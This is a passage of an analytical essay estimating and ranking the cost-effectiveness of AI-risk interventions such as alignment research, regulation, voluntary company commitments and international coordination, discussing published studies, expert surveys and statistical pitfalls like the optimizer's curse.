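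Timing may matter as much as the content of the bill. Suppose one year in five follows a serious incident, and the campaign's average effect of 0.5 points comes from 2.1 points in those years and 0.1 points in the others. A funder who waited for an incident would get 2.1 microdooms per $1 million, slightly more than the figure for alignment research. OpenAI's change of position after the Hugging Face attack suggests that such opportunities occur. But a campaign can use one only if it already has staff, allies and a draft bill, so funders have to spend some of the money in ordinary years.

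The figure of 0.5 also leaves out compliance costs. There seems to be no well-known public estimate of what the AI Act or the state laws cost a frontier developer, or of what the campaigns for them cost, so the figures here are illustrative. If five developers each spend $10 million a year on reports and audits for ten years, the law costs them $500 million. Raising the law's chance of passing by 0.5 percentage points then adds an expected $2.5 million to the campaign's $100 million, which hardly changes the result. A law strict enough to lower risk by a whole percentage point would probably cost more. If it cost the industry $2 billion a year over the same ten years, it would add an expected $100 million and halve the result to 0.25 microdooms per $1 million. If the law also delayed products and cost society $200 billion in all, the result would be about 0.045.

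### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, for example, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the files needed to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

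The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment or indicator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |
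| Sharing information with governments | 12.5% |

(The results text gives 22.9% for protecting model weights, but the individual scores fit the 17% in the abstract.) The top score partly reflects companies that make no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights. Of the promises in this table, that one probably bears most directly on catastrophic risk, because a thief who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

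These scores measure what companies disclose, and actual conduct could be better or worse. A company may protect its weights well and have good reason not to disclose it. But Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company did something else that undermined it. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children by partnering with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

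A score of 53% therefore can't be used in the formula as the chance that companies keep their promises. The promises also differ too much in importance. A developer could meet 29 indicators but leave most of the danger from theft in place by failing to secure its model weights.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

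The serious argument for this change, which also supports international coordination, is that a rival may overtake a company that stops alone. But commercial pressure to cut corners is also greatest in a close race, so Anthropic dropped the promise for the situation where it would have constrained the company most. A law like SB 53 would not have prevented this, because even if the pledge had been part of the framework the law requires, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text with a justification.

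### What companies would have done anyway

A voluntary commitment lowers risk only if it changes what a company does. Wang and colleagues scored each company once, so their study can't show whether companies' conduct improved after they made commitments. They recommend that companies report what they changed because of a commitment, and those reports would be the most useful evidence for a funder.

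Wang and colleagues' results do suggest that companies did much of what they promised for other reasons. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which customers want to know anyway. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. Both groups had made essentially the same promises, so the difference must come from something else, such as the money they have, the models they build, or what they were already doing. The first companies to sign also scored higher than those that signed two months later, 69% against 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments better suited the early signers' existing practices.

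The same doubt applies to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The companies also promise controls to stop their models from hacking other systems. OpenAI had already announced stronger controls and more isolated testing after the July attack, so this promise probably adds little for OpenAI.

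The outside auditor could add more, because companies have mostly tested their own models. But the accord requires no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could apparently choose a lenient auditor, whose findings would go to a committee of the company's own board. The accord also creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It leaves open the possibility of putting these measures into law later.

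### An illustrative figure for voluntary commitments

These inputs are illustrative too. A $10 million programme monitors companies, publishes scores and presses them to do better. It raises the chance that they keep their safety pledges by one percentage point, and keeping them would lower existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, from 10% to 9.98%. The expected reduction is 0.01 × 0.0002, or 2 microdooms. That is 0.2 microdooms per $1 million, or about 0.066 life-years per dollar if only people alive today count.

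The assumed reduction is a fiftieth of that for an enforced law, because the pledges are vague and mostly describe what companies already find acceptable. But the programme costs a tenth as much as the campaign for a law and changes the relevant chance by twice as much, so its result per dollar is two fifths of the figure for regulation.

A reasonable 90% interval is 0.02 to 2 microdooms per $1 million. Each of the two inputs could be about five times too high or too low, so the combined estimate could be off by a factor of roughly ten either way. The interval is narrower than the one for regulation because a funder can watch how companies respond to scores and pressure each year, whereas an attempt to pass a law mostly ends in success or failure. Assuming a lognormal distribution, the mean is about 0.53 microdooms per $1 million.

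The median of 0.2 assumes that, without the pledges, companies would have done none of what they promised. If they would have done three quarters of it anyway, and that would have brought three quarters of the benefit, the median falls to 0.05. The median also assumes that the pledges last until dangerous systems arrive. If each pledge has a 20% chance of being withdrawn each year, about a third will remain after five years. Together, the corrections reduce the median to about 0.016, just below the interval's lower bound.

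Keeping pledges also costs companies money. If better security and outside audits cost them $1 billion over the period, raising the chance that they keep their pledges by one percentage point adds an expected $10 million to the programme's own $10 million cost. Counting both as costs to society lowers the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1 microdooms per $1 million.

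## Published attempts to rank unlike interventions

The illustrations put alignment research first, at 2 microdooms per $1 million, and voluntary commitments last, at 0.2. That order comes from made-up inputs, so it isn't evidence of which kind of work does more good. A real ranking needs people who know the work to compare the interventions directly, and few have tried. Davis complains in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that funders often divide money between causes by intuition, because very few research organisations compare the cost-effectiveness of specific interventions across causes.

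### A simulation without agreed inputs

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a software tool that compares work on existential risk with work on global health and animal welfare. It gives results in healthy years of life per $1,000. The user enters a range for each uncertain input, and the program draws from those ranges 150,000 times. In each draw, it randomly determines whether the project works, rather than multiplying the benefit by the chance of success as many models do. Most draws therefore show no benefit, and a few show harm.

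The tool includes two projects meant to reduce the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. One is small, and the other is a "megaproject" costing $8 billion to $20 billion. The tool can therefore compare AI safety with other causes, but it has no separate entries for treaties, laws or chip controls.

Users report that the default settings give the small project a 96.4% chance of doing nothing and the megaproject a 97.3% chance. Any effect has a 70% chance of being good, so the small project lowers the risk in 2.5% of cases and raises it in 1.1%, while the megaproject lowers it in 1.9% and raises it in 0.8%. Comments under *Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model* are consistent with these numbers. One user asks why the larger project is more likely to fail, and another gives its chance of success as 3%, close to its 2.7% chance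 of having any effect.

The 0.6% reduction in existential risk mentioned earlier is the figure for the megaproject. If that means percentage points, the project averts 0.3 to 0.75 microdooms per $1 million, which is near the bottom of the illustrative interval for alignment research. If it means 0.6% of a 10% risk, the result is a tenth of that and falls below the interval. For the small project, a user quotes a reduction of 1 to 55 microdooms, which would cost $0.5 million to $27.5 million at the illustrative rate of 2 microdooms per $1 million.

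One user thought $8 billion should buy much more than a 3% chance of success. A member of the Rethink Priorities team replied that money helps only if alignment is neither too hard to solve nor so easy that companies would solve it anyway, and that even then someone has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution. These are reasonable grounds for a low number, but not for choosing 3% over 1% or 10%.

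The chance of harm matters more than the chance of doing nothing. Halving the chance that a project has any effect halves its expected value, but raising the chance of harm can make it negative. The table starts from the illustrative figure for alignment research, 2 microdooms per $1 million, and varies only the chance that an effect is harmful.

| Chance that an effect is harmful | Result if harm is as large as the benefit | Result if harm is 30% as large |
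|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% (the tool's default) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.7 |
| 70% | −0.8 | 0.2 |

When Rethink Priorities ran the tool with a long future, the expected value of the existential risk projects swung between positive and negative from one run to the next, and settled only after billions of draws. It swung because a few lucky or unlucky draws, each worth an enormous number of lives, determine the average. For the small project, a reduction of 55 microdooms changes whether humanity survives in about eight of 150,000 draws, and a reduction of one microdoom will usually change none.

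More computing power solves that problem, but users still have to choose the inputs. The team had meant to supply defaults based on the best evidence and expert opinion, but could not agree on them, and one member told users to put very little trust in the defaults. The inputs may also depend on one another in ways the tool ignores. Rethink Priorities gives the example of projects that are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space, which could make their expected value massively negative.

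Even the ranking of whole causes depends on the settings. A user noticed that a project to prevent natural disasters came out about as cost-effective as the two AI projects, although the risk of extinction from natural disasters is tiny. This happened because the default settings look only 1,000 years ahead and also count disasters that kill many people without ending humanity. Much of the project's value came from preventing those smaller disasters.

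Rethink Priorities has since built another model to advise donors. Many donors give through funds, so Rethink Priorities uses the model to evaluate whole funds, based on the marginal cost-effectiveness of the interventions each fund supports.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

Sempere (2022) ran a smaller experiment, reported in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, in which six researchers compared nine of the foundation's grants. (Sempere is the NunoSempere who collected prices per basis point.) The grants covered very different work, including $1.1 million for technical research at Berkeley, about the same for fellowships, $400,000 for policy seminars at the Wilson Center in Washington, and $430,000 for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford.

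The researchers estimated how much good each grant had done relative to the others, counting only what would not have happened without the money. A good project that could easily have found another funder might therefore score low. Like microdooms, these relative values don't require an estimate of how many future lives are at stake. A funder can compare cost-effectiveness by dividing each grant's relative value by the amount granted.

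Each researcher worked through several steps:

1. They compared grants in pairs, and an app turned the answers into a single scale.
2. They grouped similar grants, compared each with a reference grant in its group, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.
3. They looked at both sets of results and gave a best guess.
4. About a month later they discussed the grants for an hour and then divided roughly 100 points among them.

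One researcher skipped the second step, and another missed the discussion and read the notes instead.

In the first two steps, the same person often gave very different answers for the same grant. For five of the grants, the 90% intervals from the two methods failed to overlap in 9 of 25 cases, and two of the five researchers accounted for eight of the nine. Well-calibrated 90% intervals for the same quantity would rarely fail to overlap. Sempere also thought many of the ranges were too narrow. Some researchers may have given a range for a grant's expected value when the question was about its actual value, which is more uncertain.

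Most of the researchers attributed a large share of the total value to one grant. Before the discussion, one researcher attributed 71% of the nine grants' value to the Oxford grant, 3.3 times as much as to the next most valuable grant. Oxford received at most 11% of the money, so this researcher thought the grant had done more than six times as much good per dollar as the average. Many researchers considered several other grants close to worthless, and they disagreed about whether some had done harm.

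After the discussion, the researchers' answers were closer. For one grant, the narrowest of the six final intervals ran from 48 to 90 and the widest from 0.1 to 1,000. All six contain the values from 48 to 54, and Sempere describes the final estimates as mostly in agreement. But overlap is weak evidence of agreement here, because an interval as wide as the widest one overlaps with almost anything. Its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 10, while that of another researcher's interval, 23 to 233, is 73, so a funder would value the grant very differently depending on which interval they used.

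The researchers' estimates may have moved closer together because the researchers learned from one another, or because they deferred to whoever sounded most confident. Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, and suggests asking a separate group to repeat the exercise. The first group was not very independent from the start, because Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted and gave them a briefing that included some of his own opinions about the grants.

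The experiment took only 20 to 40 hours, or about three to five hours per grant. Sempere estimates that one or two people working full time could rate every grant made each year in effective altruism, the movement many of these funders belong to. But for important decisions he prefers to write out each step from the grant to the reduction in risk.

He tries this for the Oxford group, known as GovAI. He assumes a 12% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, a 30% chance that it is then built in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it in that case. He also assumes that GovAI's influence raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. Multiplying gives

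**0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.16%,**

or 16 basis points. Sempere prints 8.1, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. He then replaces the single numbers with ranges and reports 52 basis points. His ranges actually give a mean of about 5, so the decimal point seems to have slipped. Corrected, the version with ranges gives a lower result than the version with single numbers, mainly because Sempere had become less optimistic about GovAI's influence.

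Five basis points are 500 microdooms, which would cost $250 million at the illustrative rate for alignment research. One researcher also gave a high estimate for Christiano, a 0.03% reduction in existential risk per year of his work. If that means percentage points, and a year of his work costs $250,000, it comes to 1,200 microdooms per $1 million. Either these were exceptional opportunities or the estimates were far too optimistic, and a funder can't determine which from the experiment.

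Readers can find such errors if the analyst shows the inputs. In the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written matrix of AI safety work has a row for interpretability, which is research into how AI models work internally. The row lists spending of $12 million a year and a risk reduction of 15% to 30%. Those figures imply a cost of $0.4 million to $0.8 million per 1% reduction, but the row lists $1.7 million to $3.5 million, which would fit a budget of about $52 million. Correcting the division would not make the row useful, because a guess about a field's total effect can't support a cost estimate to two significant figures.

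### Ranking by how little money a field has

In his 2025 review for Rethink Priorities, Dickens favours policy advocacy over technical research but doesn't measure them in a common unit. He didn't fully compare the two, because he set technical research aside at the start, since other grantmakers with more expertise were already looking for neglected projects there. He then spent three months on two areas, advocacy about existential risk and the effects of AI on animals. He has no background in policy and warns that he may have missed important work.

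Dickens's main reason is that advocacy gets much less money than research. According to the review's summary, funding for getting safety measures adopted is less than a tenth of funding for research, based on quick estimates. Another estimate, from LinkedIn data, is that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. AI companies also pay for safety research, but he thinks they spend their policy money mostly on opposing regulation.

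Under the rule of fixed returns per doubling, used earlier for alignment research, this argument depends on how much risk each doubling of funding removes. Suppose research gets $500 million a year and advocacy $50 million. If doubling either one removed 7% of the risk, the next $1 million would avert 2 microdooms in research and 20 in advocacy. If doubling advocacy removed only 0.7%, they would tie. The funding gap therefore favors advocacy only if one already believes that doubling it would do more than a tenth as much as doubling research. Dickens uses a similar rule in arguing for work on AI and animals, saying that cost-effectiveness is "maybe" inversely proportional to the money already invested.

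Spending on advocacy may also work differently from spending on alignment research, because companies that oppose a bill can respond to a larger campaign by spending more themselves, while alignment researchers have no such opponent. A small advocacy budget might therefore mean either that the next dollar is unusually valuable or that the other side can easily offset its effect.

Dickens's second reason is that time is probably short. Ideally, he says, researchers would spend 10 to 20 years working out good policies before anyone campaigned for them, but he thinks transformative AI will probably arrive sooner. He also thinks governments already have some idea of how to regulate it. This is a good argument for favoring advocacy over further policy research, but a weaker one for favoring it over technical research, some of which could also produce results within a few years.

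Dickens also thinks policy has better odds of success. He argues that researchers know enough about alignment to say they are nowhere near solving it, but that it is less clear what good regulation would take. That uncertainty doesn't make regulation easy. His stronger evidence is that the public supports regulation and that California's legislature passed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. He takes this as a sign that success is close, but SB 53, the law California passed the next year, was milder. Weak laws worry him less because, in his brief look at history, they led to stronger ones more often than not.

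He finds it hardest to dismiss the objection that advocacy can backfire. Some people he respects think it backfires by default, and he doesn't understand why. He found evidence that peaceful protests increase public support, and he infers that milder advocacy is unlikely to do harm, though he has no direct evidence of this. He also believes that much past advocacy did backfire, because telling people that AI would be important encouraged them to build it. He advises campaigners to stress the danger instead.

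A chance of harm could cancel the advantage advocacy gets from low funding. In the example where the next $1 million averts ten times as much risk in advocacy as in research, the two are equal if advocacy has a 45% chance of doing as much harm as it would otherwise do good and research carries no such risk. Few advocates would accept that the chance is as high as 45%. But if doubling advocacy funding does only a fifth as much as doubling research funding, advocacy has only a twofold lead, and a 25% chance of harm would remove it.

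Other critics object that regulation delays the benefits of AI, including technologies that could prevent other catastrophes. Dickens replies that most people who study existential risks think AI poses 10 to 100 times as much risk as everything else combined, so delay is worthwhile if it makes AI meaningfully safer. He dismisses the objection about lost benefits because he thinks future generations matter about as much as present ones. A funder who counts only people alive today can't use that argument and has to weigh the deaths during the delay.

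### Experts judging a bundle of measures

The largest of these exercises, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in late 2025. The experts all answered the same questions, but the questions combined all the safety measures into one scenario. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. There were three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

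The survey covered 24 risks, and the experts rated severity only for risks in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a world where organisations and governments add no new AI safety measures, and once for a world where they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average chance of a catastrophe in each world. For misalignment, the first figure is the second plus the reported fall.

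| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Share of the chance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

The experts expected the measures to reduce the severity of all 24 risks. Without new measures, 18 of the risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With the measures, five still had more than 10%, and all 24 had at least 5%. Adding these chances together would be a mistake because one disaster could count under several risks.

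The experts disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Saeri and colleagues found that they differed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is the number a funder needs. When each expert chose three top concerns, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists. The experts agreed more about who should act, and for most risks they gave the main responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

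These catastrophes can also be far smaller than existential ones. An event counts if it kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in losses, or does comparable damage to something like democracy. Lowering the chance of a million deaths by 10 percentage points saves 100,000 lives in expectation. At 40 years each, that is 4 million life-years, about as many as averting 12 microdooms would save if only people alive today count. Lowering existential risk by 10 points would avert 100,000 microdooms. The experts' answers could represent any amount between these two, so a funder can't convert them into years per dollar.

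The survey also can't show which measures work best. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second world short, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies. One expert might have imagined strict licensing, while another imagined better testing by companies. The researchers didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

Even if the experts had all pictured the same package, we could not use its total effect to rank its parts by effect per dollar. Suppose measure A costs $100 million, measure B costs $10 million, and together they lower a risk by 10 percentage points. If A accounts for 9.5 points and B for 0.5, A does almost twice as much per dollar. If each accounts for 5 points, B does ten times as much per dollar. The experts would report the same 10-point reduction in both cases.

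The size of the fall for each risk doesn't help much either. Measures against developers' competition remove more than half of the chance of catastrophe, the largest share in the table, but experts may have thought that risk easier to reduce or assumed that companies and governments would make a special effort there. The total does limit how much each measure could achieve. If no measure in the package does harm, none of them can lower the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by more than about 10 percentage points on its own.

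To rank the measures, a survey would have to describe each one separately, give its cost, and ask how much the risk would change if that measure alone were added. Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study of how effective and practical individual measures are.

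## What overlapping ranges do to a ranking

The table lists the illustrative figures for the five kinds of intervention, in microdooms averted per $1 million. Their inputs are made up, but the figures can still show how uncertainty affects a ranking.

| Intervention | Median | 90% interval | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 2 | 0.2 to 20 | 5.3 |
| Compute governance | 0.8 | 0.027 to 24 | 6.8 |
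| International coordination | 0.5 | 0.005 to 50 | 25 |
| National regulation | 0.5 | 0.017 to 15 | 4.2 |
| Voluntary commitments | 0.2 | 0.02 to 2 | 0.5 |

Alignment research has the highest median, and international coordination ties with regulation for third. Ranked by mean, international coordination comes first by a wide margin and alignment research drops to third.

### Why the mean and the median disagree

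Each figure follows a lognormal distribution, so its logarithm is bell-shaped. If the 90% interval extends a factor of k either way from the median, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is σ = ln k ÷ 1.645. This log standard deviation is 1.4 for a factor of 10, 2.07 for a factor of 30 and 2.8 for a factor of 100. The mean is then

**mean = median × e^(σ²/2).**

It is 2.7 times the median for alignment research and voluntary commitments, 8.5 times for compute governance and regulation, and 50 times for international coordination.

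International coordination and regulation have the same median, so the sixfold difference between their means comes entirely from the width of their ranges. A modeller who becomes less sure about a treaty campaign raises its mean, even without learning anything good about it, because the result can't fall below zero but can rise very far. A wider range therefore adds more at the top than it takes away at the bottom.

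For a funder who wants to secure as many expected years of life as possible, the mean is the right number in principle because, unlike the median, it weights an unlikely success in proportion to its size. But the mean of a very wide distribution depends on outcomes that nobody has thought about carefully. Half of international coordination's mean comes from the best 1 in 400 outcomes, in which the programme averts more than about 1,270 microdooms per $1 million. Since the programme costs $100 million, it would have to lower existential risk by at least 12.7 percentage points, which is impossible if the risk is only 10%.

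A modeller can exclude such outcomes with a cap. If no programme can remove more than the whole 10% risk, international coordination's mean falls from 25 to 15. If a programme also can't raise the chance of its policy by more than 10 percentage points, it can avert at most 10,000 microdooms, even when the policy would remove the whole risk. International coordination's mean then falls to 7.5 and compute governance's to 5.7. Applying the same limit to alignment research leaves its mean at 5.3. Neither cap changes any median or 90% interval in the table, so two modellers could publish identical intervals and still disagree by a factor of three about international coordination's mean.

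### How often one intervention beats another

All five intervals include the values from 0.2 to 2. It is tempting to conclude that nobody can rank the interventions, but overlap alone doesn't settle how sure a ranking is. A funder needs the probability that one intervention really does more per dollar than another. If the errors in two lognormal estimates are independent, that probability is

**P(A beats B) = Φ( ln(median of A ÷ median of B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²) ),**

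where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. For alignment research and voluntary commitments, the calculation is ln 10 ÷ √(1.4² + 1.4²) = 1.16, which gives 88%. The table has the other comparisons, along with the chance that each intervention is the best of all five.

| Intervention | Chance that alignment research beats it | Chance that it is the best of the five |
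|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | – | 36% |
| Compute governance | 64% | 22% |
| International coordination | 67% | 23% |
| National regulation | 71% | 16% |
| Voluntary commitments | 88% | 3% |

Alignment research is more likely than not to beat each of the other interventions when they are compared one at a time, but it probably isn't the best of them all. These probabilities also don't measure how much better one intervention is than another. Alignment research beats international coordination two times in three, but its mean is much lower because international coordination leads by far more when it comes out ahead.

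### Errors that two estimates share

Independence is a poor assumption here, because all five figures depend on the size of the AI risk. If doubling the alignment field removes 7% of the risk, it averts twice as many microdooms when the risk is 20% as when it is 10%. The same is true of safety pledges that remove a fixed fraction of the risk. Overestimating the risk threefold therefore makes both interventions look three times as effective as they are, but doesn't change the ratio between them.

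Suppose uncertainty about the AI risk has a log standard deviation of 1.2, which means the true value could be about seven times higher or lower. Alignment research and voluntary commitments each have a total log standard deviation of 1.4, so the part they don't share is √(1.4² − 1.2²) = 0.72. Only this part can change their order. The calculation becomes ln 10 ÷ √(0.72² + 0.72²) = 2.26, and the probability that alignment research is better rises from 88% to 99%. The intervals in the first table don't change, so a reader can't tell from them alone whether the uncertainty is shared.

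The AI risk plays a larger role in this example than in the original illustration, where it ranged from 2.6% to 38%, a log standard deviation of 0.81. With that value, the probability rises only to 92%.

Sharing a factor also helps less when most of the uncertainty lies elsewhere. If all five figures share the AI risk, with a log standard deviation of 1.2, the probability that alignment research beats compute governance rises from 64% to 69%, while the probability that it beats international coordination rises only from 67% to 70%. The second increase is smaller because a treaty campaign's influence on two governments is so uncertain that removing the doubt about AI risk makes little difference.

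Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, show why so much of the error is common to different interventions. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace how an accident could happen. In their tree, a catastrophe needs six conditions:

- an AI that improves itself can become superintelligent;
- somebody builds such an AI;
- attempts to contain it fail;
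- attempts to give it safe goals fail;
- it doesn't adopt safe goals of its own accord;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

Different interventions act on different conditions. Review boards might stop a dangerous project, for instance, while safety research might produce safer goals. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the conditions, but the risk is the product of six probabilities, each given that the earlier conditions hold. An intervention that cuts one of the six by a tenth therefore cuts the risk by a tenth. If a modeller has set the chance that superintelligence is possible at 90% and it should be 45%, correcting it halves the benefits of both review boards and safety research, so the error cancels when the two are compared.

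Some errors push two estimates in opposite directions. If alignment is harder than expected, research will achieve less, and an agreement to wait may be worth more. Such errors make the ranking less certain, but only slightly when the ranges are already wide. If a factor with a log standard deviation of 1 raised one estimate and lowered the other, the chance that alignment research beats international coordination would fall from 67% to 66%.

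### How far apart forecasters are

People disagree about AI risk at least as much as the example assumes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were either experts in relevant fields or superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They discussed their reasons and could earn money for persuading one another. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, an eightfold gap.

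Since the illustrative figures assume a 10% risk, the table shows what happens to two of them under the tournament's medians. (Extinction by 2100 is a narrower outcome than existential risk, so the match is loose.)

| AI risk | Alignment research | Voluntary commitments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (illustration) | 2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 3% (experts) | 0.6 | 0.06 | 10 |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.076 | 0.0076 | 10 |

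A superforecaster and an expert who disagree only about the level of AI risk will rank the two interventions identically. They may still disagree about whether to fund either one, because the level of AI risk affects how the interventions compare with a malaria charity. Their disagreement may matter less when the alternative is work on another threat to humanity, since participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war.

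*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) found that experts and superforecasters converged very little after months of debate, and that their largest disagreements were about AI. Differences between the groups may explain some of the disagreement. According to a comment on the announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

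The way the organisers asked the question may also have affected the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, but a reader objected that even a much weaker effect could change the estimates enormously. Such an error would again affect all five interventions equally and would not change their order.

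Results since 2022 haven't shown whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines 38 resolved questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. These results somewhat favour the experts on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views about extinction.

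In May and June 2026, members of the institute's newer panel estimated the probability that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert estimate of 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. These figures can't replace the 3% for extinction, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much less extreme. But they show that the speed of AI progress is another uncertainty that could change the value of all five interventions.

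### Report the ratio, not just two ranges

A modeller can show how much of the error cancels by publishing the distribution of the ratio between two interventions. This takes almost no extra work in a Monte Carlo simulation. In each draw, the modeller picks one value for the AI risk, uses it for every intervention, and records how many times better one is than another. Simulating each intervention separately loses this information, because each simulation draws its own value for the risk.

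The median ratio of alignment research to voluntary commitments is 10. Its 90% interval is 0.39 to 260 if the errors are independent. If both estimates depend on the same AI risk, which has a log standard deviation of 1.2, the interval is 1.9 to 53, entirely above 1. Using only their separate ranges, a reader might divide the lowest figure for alignment research by the highest for commitments, and the highest by the lowest, to get 0.1 to 1,000. That range is too wide even for independent errors, because it assumes that the two estimates are at opposite extremes.

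The mean of a ratio can mislead badly. With independent errors, the mean ratio of alignment research's cost-effectiveness to international coordination's is more than 500, but the mean of the inverse ratio is also more than 30. Both means are correct because a few extreme draws dominate each of them, but neither helps a funder choose. The median ratio, its interval, and the share of draws in which one intervention is more cost-effective than the other are much more informative. Denkenberger and colleagues published a figure of this last kind, an 84% chance that resilient foods are more cost-effective than AGI safety.

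### The optimizer's curse

The top-ranked option's value tends to be overestimated, even if every estimate is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent, unbiased error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because the top option is usually one whose error raised its estimate. With five options the average is 1.16, and with ten it is 1.54.

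*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the truly best option. That difference averages zero for the truly best option, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

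Errors on a logarithmic scale multiply or divide an estimate by some factor. Suppose five interventions were equally good, and each estimate had an independent error with a log standard deviation of 1.4, the smallest in the illustrative figures. The highest estimate would then typically be e^(1.16 × 1.4), or about five, times the true value.

The overestimate shrinks when the options' true values differ. If three options lie one standard deviation apart, which in this example would be about a factor of four, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations. If they lie two standard deviations apart, the figures are 92% and 0.21. These numbers come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which originally gave the overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05.

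The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in expecting too much from the chosen option, not in choosing badly. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the funder's best choice.

When some estimates are much more uncertain than others, however, the ranking leads to worse choices. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous writer titotal simulates a funder choosing among 30 charities whose true effects have a standard deviation of 100 lives per $1 million. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 lives for the well-studied half of the charities and 200 for the speculative half. The speculative charities are no better on average, but one of them tops the ranking 93% of the time, usually wrongly. A funder who picked the top-ranked well-studied charity would save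 nearly twice as many lives as one who picked the top-ranked charity overall.

Similarly, international coordination has a high mean and ranks first because its range is the widest. Its inputs give no reason to think it does more good than regulation.

### Pulling the estimates towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior, a distribution that describes how good such options usually are, and to treat each new estimate as noisy evidence. The adjusted value is a weighted average of the estimate and the middle of the prior. If τ is the standard deviation of the prior and σ that of the estimate's error, the weight on the estimate is

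**w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²).**

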